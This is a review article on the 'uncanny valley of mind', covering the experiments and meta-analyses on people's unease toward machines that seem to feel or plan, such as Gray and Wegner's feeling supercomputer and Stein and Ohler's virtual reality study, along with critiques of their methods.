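# The Uncanny Valley of Mind and Aversion to Machines with Humanlike Minds

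## What the uncanny valley of mind is and how it is measured

The uncanny valley of mind is a proposed rise in unease when a machine's mental abilities, rather than its looks, seem too humanlike. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) gave people a short description of one of two computers, neither of which looked like a person. Readers were almost untroubled by an ordinary supercomputer that was like any other computer but faster (1.22 on a scale of unease from 1 to 5), but they were more uneasy about one that could also feel hunger and fear (3.27). The idea grew out of older research on robots that look like people, which is also the source of most of its methods and some of its disputes.

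### Mori's proposal about looks

In 1970 Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published a short essay in an obscure Japanese journal, *Energy*. He called his idea *bukimi no tani*. According to Kageki's *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), the English phrase "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt. A complete authorized translation of the essay followed decades later.

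In that translation, *The Uncanny Valley*, Mori (2012) plots human likeness on the horizontal axis of a graph and affinity, roughly how warmly people respond, on the vertical axis. An industrial robot arm sits near the origin because it looks little like a person and people feel little for it. A toy robot with a face, two arms and two legs sits halfway up the first hill. After that hill, the curve drops steeply into the valley. Mori's main example is a prosthetic hand with veins, fingernails and fingerprints, which passes for real until someone shakes it and feels a limp, cold grip. Affinity then turns negative. Beyond the valley, the curve climbs to a second peak, where a healthy living person sits.

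Mori thought that movement would make the peaks higher and the valley deeper. He advised designers to aim for the first peak rather than risk trying for the second. He reported no measurements. He guessed that the valley comes from an instinct for self-preservation that guards against nearby dangers such as corpses, but admitted that he had not yet thought deeply about the cause.

### Scoring unease

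To test such a curve, researchers have to measure unease, and they usually do so by asking people to rate it. Gray and Wegner had people rate how "uneasy," "unnerved" and "creeped out" they felt, each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and averaged the three ratings into a single score, called eeriness here. Averaging makes sense only if the ratings are correlated, and they were (the mean correlation in the first experiment was .67). Other laboratories have people choose a point between two opposites, such as bland–uncanny or predictable–eerie.

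Many studies measure liking instead of eeriness, which is riskier because the two can differ. *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2022) gives the example of the conductor in the film *The Polar Express*. A viewer can have warm feelings for the character and still find the animation uncanny. People can also dislike a robot for being ugly without finding it eerie.

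Scores on a 5-point scale and a 200-point scale can't be compared directly, so researchers convert differences into an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups. For example, Gray and Wegner's first experiment used short videos of a robot called Kaspar. People who saw Kaspar's humanlike face averaged 1.77 for eeriness, with a standard deviation of 0.80. People who saw only the wiring at its back averaged 1.32, with a standard deviation of 0.57. The difference is 0.45 and the typical spread is about 0.69, so d is about 0.65.

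By convention, a d of 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.65 would put roughly three quarters of the people who saw the face above the average of those who saw the wiring. But d does not measure how strong the feeling is. Both averages here are below 2 on a scale where 1 means no unease, so an effect can be medium-sized even when the robot barely bothers viewers. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, often report Hedges' g, which is d reduced slightly to correct for small samples and is interpreted the same way.

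### Whether the valley exists

Diel and colleagues pooled 247 effects from studies that appeared between 2008 and 2021 and found g = 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.22. They excluded two outliers with strong effects in the opposite direction; including them lowered g to 0.95. The pooled effect is large but probably inflated. Small studies reported bigger effects than large studies did, as we would expect if small studies that find nothing tend to stay unpublished. When Diel and colleagues dropped the 66 least precise effects, g fell to 0.68.

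The two slopes of the valley also differed greatly. On the human side, which compares an almost-human figure with a human one, g was 1.34. On the nonhuman side, which compares an almost-human figure with something more plainly artificial, it was 0.64. The smaller number matters more for Mori's idea, because people who simply liked figures better the more human they looked would also prefer a person to an android, a robot built to look very human. Only the valley hypothesis predicts that they will prefer a toy robot to the android as well.

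Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022), in *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, got a much less definite answer from 49 studies, which contained 131 evaluations of robots and 3,556 participants. They included only studies of actual robots, seen in person or in pictures or video, that used one standard questionnaire for human likeness and liking. Liking rose with human likeness, then leveled off about three quarters of the way along the scale without dropping afterward. But almost no robot averaged above 3.5 out of 5 for human likeness, so there were few data in the range where Mori put the valley. A third of the evaluations also concerned a single model, the small humanoid NAO. Mara and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the drop. They found no sign that movement sharpens the curve, though only 19 of their results came from static robots.

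These two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to. Diel and colleagues included computer-generated characters, distorted faces and morphs (blends of a human and a nonhuman picture), which cover the nearly human range that few working robots reach. But a morph can contain ghostly artifacts, which might repel viewers whatever the picture shows.

Photographs of a wide enough range of real robots avoid that problem, and they do show the valley. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, had 207 people rate 99 robot faces for human likeness and for liking, both from −100 to +100. Liking peaked at a human likeness of around −60, reached its lowest point near +10 and then rose again. These positions are relative, because raters saw only robots and spread them over the whole scale. A similar curve appeared when 61 people sorted words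 as positive or negative just after a robot face had flashed up, so the effect does not depend entirely on people's reports of their own feelings. A second indirect task gave less clear results, with a curve in people's errors but not in their response times. Yamaguchi, Bautista and Daly (2026), in *Electrophysiological Correlates of the Uncanny Valley*, have since found that the N400, an electrical brain response, also varies nonlinearly with how human a robot face looks.

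Researchers still dispute what the curve represents. Diel and Lewis (2024), in *Rethinking the uncanny valley as a moderated linear function*, had 120 students rate five kinds of face, from photographs of people to robots, at five levels of distortion. A valley-shaped curve fitted the ratings better than a single straight line. A set of straight lines, with steeper slopes allowed for the kinds of face that people process with more expertise, fitted slightly better still, explaining 46 percent of the variation rather than 43. On this account, people notice errors more keenly in the kinds of face they know well, and an android has a very human face with errors in it. The account involves no special reaction to nearly human faces. The result falls well short of refuting Mori, because the margin is thin and the winning model had more predictors, although a measure that penalizes extra predictors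 also favored it. But it does mean that a valley on a graph need not come from a dislike of the nearly human as such.

### From looks to minds

Gray and Wegner proposed that a humanlike face unsettles people partly because it leads them to see a mind that can feel behind it. If they are right, a machine with no face could also be unsettling. But this cannot fully explain unease about appearance, since, as they pointed out, monkeys show an uncanny valley too. The name "uncanny valley of mind" came later, with virtual reality experiments on computers that show empathy. The word "valley" fits loosely because experiments on machine minds mostly compare a few versions of a machine instead of tracing a curve. They can show that unease rises, but usually not that it falls again as the machine becomes even more humanlike.

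Mind perception is psychologists' term for attributing mental capacities to something, whether or not it has them. The standard vocabulary for it comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which reported a set of online surveys. Respondents compared 13 characters two at a time, including a frog, a dog, a five-month-old baby, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey on mental life covered one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and asked which of the two characters was more capable of it. The researchers then calculated each character's average score on each capacity. Using factor analysis, they found two sets of capacities that rose and fell together from one character to the next.

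The two dimensions of mind perception are experience and agency. Experience is the perceived capacity to feel and sense. Hunger, fear and pain are its clearest examples, with loadings of .97, .93 and .89 (a loading near 1 means that a capacity follows the dimension almost perfectly). Agency is the perceived capacity to plan, act and exercise self-control. Self-control loads .97 on it, morality .93 and memory .91. Several capacities load about equally on both dimensions, including consciousness (.71 on experience and .69 on agency) and thought (.68 on experience and .73 on agency). So an experimenter who tells people that a machine is "conscious" has probably raised both dimensions at once, while saying that it "feels hunger" comes close to raising experience alone.

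Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, argue that it was premature to conclude from this that people see mental life as having two parts. The survey had people compare beings with one another, so the dimensions may capture how people think beings differ, which is not necessarily how they divide up the mind. That is a fair objection to the larger claim, but it matters less for research on machines, which is concerned with how people think a computer differs from a person.

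Researchers often suspect that a robot's face makes people uneasy because it leads them to perceive experience, or feelings, in the robot. They test this with mediation analysis. In the Kaspar videos study, people who saw the robot's face rated it more capable of pain and fear than people who saw its wiring did (1.71 against 1.30), but no more capable of planning or self-control. People who perceived more experience in the robot also reported more eeriness. The product of these two links, from face to perceived experience and from perceived experience to eeriness, estimates how much of the face's effect on eeriness occurs through perceived experience. A Sobel test divides that product by its standard error. Gray and Wegner obtained Z = 2.28, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

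This does not establish that seeing feelings in the robot caused the unease. The experimenters assigned the videos at random, but not how much feeling each viewer saw in the robot. Viewers might have credited the robot with feelings because its face had already unsettled them, or some detail of the face might have produced both reactions separately. Either could give the same Z. Gray and Wegner acknowledged that the analysis was correlational, so they then varied the machine's feelings directly.

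### Three explanations of the unease

Researchers have proposed many causes of the uncanny valley, including disease avoidance and reminders of death. Three explanations matter most for machines with minds.

According to the expectation mismatch explanation, people feel uneasy when something violates what they expect of its kind. For example, they expect a computer to calculate but not to be afraid. If this explanation is right, unease should fade as people come to expect feelings in machines, even if the machines remain just as humanlike.

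According to the category violation explanation, a computer that feels makes people uneasy because it falls between person and machine, and they cannot decide which it is. People should then be most uneasy about the machines they find hardest to classify, and calm about those they firmly classify as one or the other.

The third explanation attributes the discomfort to a threat to human distinctiveness. Humanlike machines blur what sets humans apart as a group, and people who value that difference resent this. If so, reassuring people that humans are unique should reduce their unease, even if the machine and how they classify it stay the same.

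One result suggests that threat to human uniqueness does not fully explain the uncanny valley for appearance. Four studies in Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis used pictures of animals and found very large effects (g = 1.94), even though a strange-looking animal does not threaten human uniqueness. Minds may work differently. The explanations can also all be true together, because a frightened computer is unexpected, hard to classify and a threat to human uniqueness. An experiment that only compares feeling machines with unfeeling ones therefore cannot separate these explanations.

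All of these measurements concern one person's reaction to one machine. Nobody who rated Kaspar or the supercomputer gave an opinion on a machine successor, meaning an artificial being, or a population of them, that replaces humanity as the main bearer of civilization. How creepy someone finds a feeling computer may not predict whether they would accept machines like it as successors. Whether the unease has any bearing on that judgment depends largely on its cause.

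## Gray and Wegner's 2012 experiments on feeling machines and unfeeling people

Gray and Wegner attributed the unease to a mismatch with expectations. Their argument starts from the two dimensions of mind perception, agency (the capacity to plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). People think adult humans have both, but credit machines with only some agency and almost no experience. In the 2007 survey that produced the two dimensions, the robot scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency but about the same as a dead person on experience, as Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) note in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*.

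People treat the capacity to feel as more a part of a thing's essence than the capacity to plan, and they suppose that an essential trait stays the same however the thing looks. So when a machine has expressive, humanlike eyes, it appears to have feelings that the viewer assumes no machine can have. Gray and Wegner cite earlier research in which breaking deep expectations made people uneasy in many areas of life, and they infer that this conflict helps make humanlike robots unnerving.

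Gray and Wegner made three predictions. First, a robot's humanlike face should unsettle people because it makes them think the robot can feel, and thinking it can plan should make no difference. Second, a machine that can feel should unsettle people even if it has no face. Third, a human who cannot feel should also be unnerving, because people expect humans to feel. The third is the boldest, because most explanations of the uncanny valley concern how a thing looks, and a person without feelings can look ordinary.

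### Kaspar from behind and from the front

The first experiment had 120 participants, with an average age of 25, recruited in subway stations and campus dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Each person watched a 12-second video of Kaspar, a robot that researchers had used to help children with autism. People who saw its face were more uneasy than people who saw its wiring (1.77 against 1.32), and they attributed more experience to it but no more agency. When Gray and Wegner used both ratings together to predict unease, the coefficient for experience was .42, and the coefficient for agency was −.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

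Both videos showed the same robot, so differences in how two robots are built can't explain the result. But people who saw the robot from the front also saw eyes and a moving face, which could have affected their ratings apart from any feelings the robot seemed to have. The experimenters also knew which video each person was about to watch and could have influenced the ratings unintentionally, which random assignment doesn't prevent. Even a small bias could matter, because the effect was less than half a point.

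*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of the uncanny valley and trust, counts Gray and Wegner's paper among the methodologically weak ones because it tested a single android and so could not identify a valley. This is correct for the Kaspar experiment, since two views of one robot cannot show a curve. Gray and Wegner's claim to have found support for the uncanny valley was too strong. The objection matters less for their other two experiments, which did not depend on a curve.

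### A supercomputer that feels

In the second experiment, 45 people with an average age of 19 read one of three descriptions of "the Delta-Cray supercomputer." This time the experimenters did not know which version each person read. One version described an ordinary computer, another a computer that could feel hunger and fear, and the third a computer that could "independently execute actions" and had self-control and the capacity to plan ahead. The planning computer averaged 1.36 for eeriness, close to the ordinary computer's 1.22 and far below the feeling computer's 3.27.

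Readers accepted the descriptions, rating the feeling computer at 4.53 out of 5 for experience and each of the others at 1.03. Since 1 was the lowest possible score, almost nobody thought a computer could feel anything unless told it could. This is fairly direct evidence for one premise of the argument.

The planning text had a weaker effect than the feeling text, but not by enough to explain the difference in unease. It raised perceived agency by about 2.1 points, while the feeling text raised perceived experience by 3.5. Unease rose by roughly 0.6 points for each point of perceived experience and by less than 0.1 for each point of perceived agency.

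The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. The averages and standard deviations imply a d of about 4.4 between the feeling computer and the ordinary one, so the two sets of scores would barely overlap. The d is this large partly because almost everyone gave the ordinary computer the lowest scores, which makes the typical spread very small. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) asked much larger groups the same three unease questions in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* and got d = 0.98 and d = 0.74.

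The result for planning is also weaker than it looks. Gray and Wegner report no significant difference between the planning computer and the ordinary one (p = .41). But the difference was 0.14, a d of about 0.4, and an experiment with about 15 readers per version would usually miss an effect of that size. The experiment showed that a computer that feels unsettles people far more than one that plans, but it left open whether planning unsettles them a little. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, cite later vignette studies in which readers found planning robots eerier than mere tools.

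The wording is another problem. Hunger and fear are unpleasant and might give a machine a reason to act, while "self-control" is reassuring. Some of the unease may therefore have come from the particular feelings named in the text, or from what a machine with those feelings might do, rather than from the idea of a machine feeling anything at all. A computer that felt only contentment would have helped to separate these possibilities, but Gray and Wegner did not include one.

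### A man who cannot feel

The third experiment tested the reverse idea, that a person without feelings would seem eerie. Forty-four people, again with an average age of 19, saw a picture of a man and read one of three descriptions of his mental capacities. In one version the man was "quite normal." In another he could not plan, make goals or do things that a normal person can do. In the last he could not feel pain, pleasure or fear, or otherwise experience what a normal person can. The experimenters did not know who had read which description. The man who could not feel received an average eeriness rating of 2.88, compared with 1.88 for the normal man and 1.98 for the man who could not plan.

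The difference between the unfeeling man and the normal man has a d of about 1.1, which is large but believable. Gray and Wegner report that the differences between descriptions explained 49 percent of the variation in unease, but their test statistic implies about 24 percent. Since 0.49 is the square root of 0.24, they probably printed the unsquared figure by mistake. The finding is statistically significant either way.

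All the ratings in the three experiments used the same scale from 1 to 5, so they can be set side by side:

| What people saw or read about | Perceived experience | Perceived agency | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspar, wiring visible | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| Kaspar, face visible | 1.71 | 1.87 | 1.77 |
| Ordinary supercomputer | 1.03 | 1.83 | 1.22 |
| Supercomputer that can plan | 1.03 | 3.97 | 1.36 |
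| Supercomputer that can feel | 4.53 | 1.83 | 3.27 |
| Normal man | 3.68 | 4.14 | 1.88 |
| Man who cannot plan | 4.10 | 2.30 | 1.98 |
| Man who cannot feel | 1.70 | 3.50 | 2.88 |

The normal man scored oddly low for the capacity to feel pain and fear, with a mean of only 3.68 and a standard deviation of 1.73, so a fair number of readers must have given him a low score. They may have been careless, or the phrase "quite normal" may have made them suspicious. He was also rated slightly more unsettling than Kaspar's face. Different people rated the two, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the reaction to Kaspar was mild.

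By a rough estimate from the table, perceived feeling could explain about half of Kaspar's effect. Kaspar's face raised perceived experience by 0.41 points. If each point added as much unease as it did for the supercomputer, that would account for about 0.24 of the 0.45-point rise in eeriness, and something else about the face would have to account for the rest. This fits Gray and Wegner's conclusion that perceived experience explains the effect "at least partially."

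The unfeeling man is the most useful case for comparing explanations of the unease. Expectation mismatch easily explains the reaction to him, because people expect a man to feel. Category violation does too, since a man without feelings seems to fall somewhere between a person and a machine. Threat to human distinctiveness fits less well because he isn't a machine acquiring a human trait, although one could argue that a person who lacks a human trait also blurs the line between people and machines.

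But the man described as unable to feel may also have seemed dangerous. Gray and Wegner suggest that their account explains why psychopaths are unnerving, since people expect a human being to be capable of fear and love. A simpler reason is that psychopaths sometimes hurt people. Someone who has never felt pain or fear might not understand them in others, and because the description did not rule this out, readers could have worried about how the man would behave.

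Familiarity is another possible explanation. Gray and Wegner accept that it probably partly explains why the planning computer troubled so few readers, since some machines already act with considerable independence. It may also explain the reaction to the man who cannot plan. Many people have known someone who lost the ability to plan, through dementia for example, while hardly anyone has met a person who feels nothing. Familiarity still creates a kind of expectation, but a shallower one than a belief about the essence of human beings.

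Gray and Wegner also connect the unfeeling man with the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that is just like a normal person except that it has no conscious experience. The comparison is imperfect because a philosophical zombie would flinch and complain of pain like anyone else, so nobody could tell it apart from a normal person. But readers of the vignette were told about the man's condition, and they could reasonably have imagined him behaving strangely.

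### Do people hold the expectations that the argument assumes?

A small side study by Gray and Wegner poses a problem for their explanation. They asked 28 people online how well various words for agency and experience, such as "self-control" and "hunger," describe typical humans and typical computers. Participants rated the words as fitting humans much better (an average of 7.20 on an 11-point scale, against 1.26 for computers), and agency words as fitting better than experience words overall (4.74 against 3.72). But the gap between humans and computers was about as wide for agency as for experience, with no statistical interaction (p = .89).

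Gray and Wegner present this as ruling out the rival explanation that feeling computers are eerie only because words like "hunger" belong more exclusively to humans than words like "self-control" do. It does count against that explanation, but it also counts against their own, because the averages (about 1.8 for agency and 0.8 for experience) imply that people thought neither kind of word described computers well. A computer with self-control should then have been nearly as surprising and unsettling as one with feelings, but it was hardly unsettling at all. The explanation that feeling computers threaten human distinctiveness has the same problem, since people consider planning just as human as feeling, and a computer that plans should therefore also seem threatening.

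Gray and Wegner reply that people emphasize agency when asked directly about the human mind, but that their emotional expectations, or "deeper affective expectancies," concern experience. They argue that violating these expectations produces the unease. In support, they mention two follow-up studies. In one, participants rated agency as more characteristic of the human mind than experience. In the other, Gray used an implicit association test, which has people sort words into categories as fast as they can and treats faster sorting as a sign that two ideas go together in their minds. Participants associated "human mind" more strongly with experience words than with agency words.

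The implicit test provides only limited support. The paper cites unpublished raw data from 2010 for it and reports neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect. The test also concerned the human mind, so it could help explain why an unfeeling man is disturbing, but it did not measure what people expect of computers, which the supercomputer experiment depends on.

Without an independent measure, the reply is close to circular, because Gray and Wegner explain the unease by a deep expectation about experience and then treat the unease as evidence of that expectation. Their introduction relies on surveys that asked people directly, and they distinguish stated from emotional expectations only after the side study's result. The 2010 date suggests that Gray already had the idea and did not invent it to rescue the theory, but its use to defend these experiments looks added afterwards.

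The reply may also be unnecessary, because explicit ratings have shown the pattern that Gray and Wegner needed. Ladak and colleagues had 975 people in the United States rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities from 0 to 100. An adult human averaged 96.93 for experience, while the AI systems ranged from 4.86 for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner to 16.87 for a robotic puppy called Jennie. For agency, the human averaged 93.72 and the AI systems ranged from 21.85 to 39.42. The AI systems all trailed the human by at least 80 points on experience, but by no more than 72 on agency.

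The side study may have missed this difference because it was small and asked how well words characterize computers, which is not quite the same as asking what a machine is capable of. AI systems in 2025 also plan more than an ordinary computer did in 2012, which narrows the gap in agency between machines and people. But the 2007 survey had already found that people saw a robot as having moderate agency and almost no experience, so the difference is probably not just a product of recent technology. On balance, the premise that people find feeling especially unexpected in machines seems right, and the side study is weak evidence against it.

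People's stated views about what makes us human can also shift after they read about machines. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* reports experiments with Chinese participants. In one, 240 people rated whether abilities such as planning are more essential for robots (1) or for humans (7). Those who had read that robots now have remarkable agency averaged 4.65, and those who had read that robots have little agency averaged 5.20. In a second experiment, with 350 people, the ratings for agency fell in the same way, but the ratings for experience did not change significantly. This fits the idea that people hold on to feeling as a human trait more firmly than they hold on to planning. It does not show that they have a separate set of emotional expectations, because these ratings were explicit too.

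Confirming that people don't expect machines to feel doesn't establish that this expectation is why feeling machines unnerve them. A proper test would change what people expect while keeping the machine the same. None of the three experiments did this, and Gray and Wegner left the effect of growing exposure to sociable robots to future research.

Children offer an indirect test, since they have had less time to learn what machines are supposed to be like. Gray applied the same account to children in *Creepiness creeps in*, written with Brink and Wellman. According to Boing Boing's *The "uncanny valley" effect might be a learned behavior* (2017), the researchers showed videos of three robots to 240 children aged 3 to 18. The most humanlike robot unsettled the older children but not those under 9. The older children also disliked the idea that a robot had a mind of its own, while the younger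 ones liked it.

We would expect this age difference if people first learn that machines have no minds and only then become uneasy about exceptions. However, as children grow up, they also learn to sort things into people and machines, and they see more films about sinister robots. The age difference therefore suggests that the unease is learned rather than inborn, but does little to show that it comes from expectation mismatch.

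### From a vignette to real machines

Gray and Wegner thought their results helped explain a general aversion to futuristic machines, writing that "we are happy to have robots that do things, but not feel things." But the experiments measured unease, not whether people wanted such machines to exist, and even the supercomputer that could feel scored only slightly above the middle of the scale.

Gray and Wegner acknowledged that they had used only one robot, one imaginary computer and one man, and that other researchers should try a wider range of stimuli. They also accepted that the uncanny valley has several causes, including facial features and the avoidance of threats. MacDorman later compared the effects of perceived minds and appearance, and challenged the claim that perceived minds are a more fundamental cause of the unease.

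Gray and Wegner's most specific prediction was that "a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions" may also be unnerving if unease comes from perceived experience and does not require a humanlike body. This was mostly hypothetical in 2012. Jang and colleagues have since studied a prototype AI counselor that disclosed its own feelings to some users in a short scripted session, but they measured reactions such as intimacy and trust, not how unnerving the counselor was.

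The prediction depends on people believing that the machine can feel. Gray and Wegner told participants that the supercomputer could feel, and participants accepted this. A chatbot only produces words about feelings, and its users can decide that it has none. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, participants rated ChatGPT as no more capable of pleasure and pain than a rock. Even Replika, a chatbot built for companionship and emotional support, scored below the robotic puppy, which averaged under 17 out of 100. If Gray and Wegner are right, people who think an emotional chatbot feels nothing should experience little of the unease they measured, and the people it unnerves should be those who suspect that it does have feelings.

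## Virtual reality experiments on computers that show empathy

If an emotional machine makes people uneasy because they believe it has a mind, then changing that belief should change their unease, even when the machine behaves the same way. Stein and Ohler (2017) tested this in *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, the paper that introduced the term. Their 92 participants wore virtual reality headsets and watched two animated characters chat. Everyone saw the same recording, and only the explanation of who was speaking differed.

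### One conversation with four explanations

The conversation was small talk. According to ZME Science's *uncanny valley of the mind*, a male and a female character in a virtual plaza complained that the heat had exhausted them. The woman then said that she had too little free time and was annoyed that a friend was late, and the man sympathized.

Stein and Ohler told half of the viewers that people were controlling the characters and the other half that a computer was. Within each half, they told some viewers that the characters were following a script and others that the people or computer controlling them decided what to say. Each of the four groups had about 23 people. Digital Trends' *Uncanny Valley of the mind* (2017) describes one group as believing that people controlled the characters while an AI created the dialogue. That seems to be a mistake, since Stein and Ohler contrast "scripted"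 with "self-directed" actions.

Viewers who thought a computer was speaking for itself found the scene eerier than the other three groups did. A script had the opposite effect with humans, who seemed eerier when their empathy was scripted than when it was spontaneous. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. A general dislike of computers can't explain the result, because the scripted computer expressed exactly the same sympathy but seemed less eerie.

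Using a single recording avoids a problem with the Kaspar experiment, in which the people who perceived more feeling in the robot had also seen more of its face. Here every group saw the same faces, heard the same voices and watched the characters come equally close, so apart from chance, only the explanation could have made one group more uneasy than another. According to USC ICT's *Beware Emotional Robots* (2017), Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist who had no part in the work, thought it added to earlier research by showing that what people think a character represents matters as well as how it looks and moves.

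Ratings of the characters' human likeness and attractiveness did not differ significantly between groups, which is some evidence that the explanation did not change how viewers perceived the characters' looks. But with 23 people in each group, the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.85, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

The belief that Stein and Ohler isolated is also broad. Someone who thinks a computer is sympathizing on its own might conclude that it feels something, that it understands other people, or just that nobody is controlling it. Stein and Ohler attribute the unease to emotions and social understanding in something that isn't human. This is plausible, because viewers of a scripted computer can credit the sympathy to whoever wrote the script. But the experimenters varied independence, which is closer to agency than to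 experience, and every group heard an emotional conversation. Having another group watch independent computers discuss train times would have helped show whether emotion mattered. Gray and Wegner's supercomputer that could plan hardly bothered anyone, which suggests that emotion did matter.

### Why Stein and Ohler suspected a threat to human distinctiveness

Stein and Ohler proposed that the independent computer was eerie because it threatened human distinctiveness. They reached this explanation partly by ruling out those based on appearance, since the groups saw the same characters but reacted differently. In the eeriest version, unlike the others, a machine seemed to have empathy and social understanding, which Stein and Ohler consider especially human. They linked the reaction to anthropocentrism, the philosophical view that puts human beings at the center of the world.

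However, the experiment did not vary this threat. No group read that humans are unique, or that they aren't, before watching the scene. In their abstract, Stein and Ohler cautiously discuss "a possible relationship" to the idea, but in the paper's highlights they write more boldly that the uncanniness of digital minds "connects to threatened human distinctiveness."

The results fit expectation mismatch at least as well as they fit a threat to human distinctiveness. People expect computers to follow scripts, and they expect a person who offers sympathy to mean it. Violating either expectation made the scene eerier. Threat to human distinctiveness explains only the reaction to the computer, because a person who recites sympathetic lines doesn't make humans less distinctive. Expectation mismatch alone can explain both reactions, though they may have separate causes, and scripted sympathy from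 a person may be creepy because it suggests manipulation.

Stein's comments mix two different fears. He told Digital Trends that the reaction might be "an injury to narcissism," because people dislike it when other beings take over something they consider distinctively human. He also mentioned loss of control and the worry that a machine might not want to obey. But someone who doesn't think humans are special could still fear a machine that nobody controls, and someone who does could resent a perfectly obedient one. ZME Science reports that Stein planned to test whether people would be less uneasy if they felt in control of the characters. He and other researchers have since tested both control and distinctiveness more directly.

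### Belief in human uniqueness

If humanlike machines are unsettling because they threaten human uniqueness, the people who believe most strongly in that uniqueness should be the most unsettled. *Perceiving Artificial Agents* (Ratajczyk, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, includes an experiment that looked for this pattern. The 94 participants were mostly students of psychology and cognitive science, with an average age of 20.5. Half wore a headset and half used an ordinary screen.

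Participants sat in a virtual café while four male or genderless characters came in one at a time, waved and waited for a rating. From least to most humanlike, they were a plainly mechanical robot, a more humanlike robot called Ybot, an animated man called AJ and a realistic man called Brian. Participants rated each character from 1 to 4 on how frightening, repulsive, strange and disturbing it was, and the researchers added up the four ratings. Participants then answered six questions about whether features such as language, emotions and consciousness belong only to humans.

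Ybot was the eeriest character and the only one whose eeriness correlated significantly with belief in human uniqueness. The correlation was .30 for Ybot (p = .015), compared with .12 for the mechanical robot, −.16 for AJ and .01 for Brian. The headset made the experience more immersive but did not significantly affect eeriness (p = .37), so there is no particular reason to think that Stein and Ohler's result depended on virtual reality.

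Ratajczyk suggests that Ybot is close enough to the human category to threaten it, which would explain why believers in human uniqueness reacted to Ybot and not to the others. The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of .30 means belief accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in Ybot's ranking. The study did not test whether this correlation differs from the mechanical robot's .12, and in a sample of this size the difference may well not be significant. Participants also answered the questions about human uniqueness after meeting the characters, so an eerie robot could have influenced their answers. Ratajczyk acknowledges that the result is not causal.

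A more basic problem is that the questionnaire measures how far people think robots could have emotions or consciousness, so a high score reflects an expectation about robots as well as a belief about humans. Someone sure that no robot can feel should also be more surprised by one that looks as if it might. Expectation mismatch therefore predicts the same correlation as threat to human distinctiveness does. Also, the characters only walked in and waved, and nobody told participants that any of them had a mind, so the study concerns the original uncanny valley more than the uncanny valley of mind.

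### Looks against minds in a guessing game

Ratajczyk's other virtual reality experiment, *Matter Over Mind* (2026), varied both looks and minds. The final sample was 116 people, with an average age of 26.9, who had answered a Facebook advertisement. Each sat in the virtual café opposite either a realistic man or a robot and played a spoken game of twenty questions for about seven minutes. The robot's face had no expressions, only a red light that flickered when it spoke.

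Some participants believed that an AI controlled the character, and others believed that another participant in a different room did. A hidden experimenter actually chose all the replies from lines recorded by an actor. In every group, the character made a few remarks that implied feelings, such as "I'm glad I managed." The researchers borrowed part of the deception from Stein and Ohler. Participants in the AI groups first read a mock newspaper article about artificial characters with "a surprising level of empathy." Participants in the other groups overheard a staged conversation with a fictional experimenter in another laboratory, which made the human partner more believable. The researchers excluded five people from these groups who were still convinced that they had talked to a machine.

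The table gives the share of variation that each factor explained, calculated from Ratajczyk's test statistics. Figures above 3 percent are statistically significant.

| What the researchers measured | Looks (robot or man) | Supposed mind (AI or person) | Particular combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eeriness | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Likability | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Human likeness | 34.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
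| Realism of behavior | 0.1% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Heart rate | 0.7% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

Participants rated the robot as eerier than the man, but the difference only just reached significance (p = .049). Believing that an AI was speaking made no significant difference to the ratings. The effect sizes were roughly d = 0.37 for appearance and d = 0.18 for the supposed mind, and with 116 people, a gap of that size between the two could easily be due to chance. The title *Matter Over Mind* is therefore stronger than the eeriness ratings justify.

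The comparison also depends on how strongly the researchers varied each factor. They chose a robot that people had found eerie in the café study, and compared its effect with that of a newspaper article and a few mildly emotional remarks during a guessing game. A less eerie robot, or an AI that talked at length about its feelings, might have reversed the result.

Mediation analysis suggested that the robot was eerier because it seemed less human. If being too humanlike caused the eeriness, we would expect the opposite. Ratajczyk argues that moderately humanlike robots fall into a separate uncanny valley, perhaps because people can't read emotions in their faces. However, the experiment used only two characters, so it can't show whether there is such a valley or people simply prefer human figures.

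Participants' hearts beat faster when they thought they were playing against a person (p = .009), which shows that the deception worked. Skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly, reacted more strongly to the man's remarks than to those of the robot, even though the robot was eerier. This is evidence against a simple link between arousal and eeriness. The p-values for skin conductance are probably too small, though, because the analysis seems to have treated about 600 reactions from 112 people as independent.

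Ratajczyk goes too far in concluding, contrary to Gray and Wegner's prediction, that signs of an ability to feel do not make a character eerier. The researchers asked participants whether they had talked to a human or an AI, but report no ratings of whether the AI could feel, so we don't know how many people believed the newspaper article. The experiment also compared the supposedly feeling AI only with a person, who has feelings too, whereas Gray and Wegner's study included an unfeeling machine.

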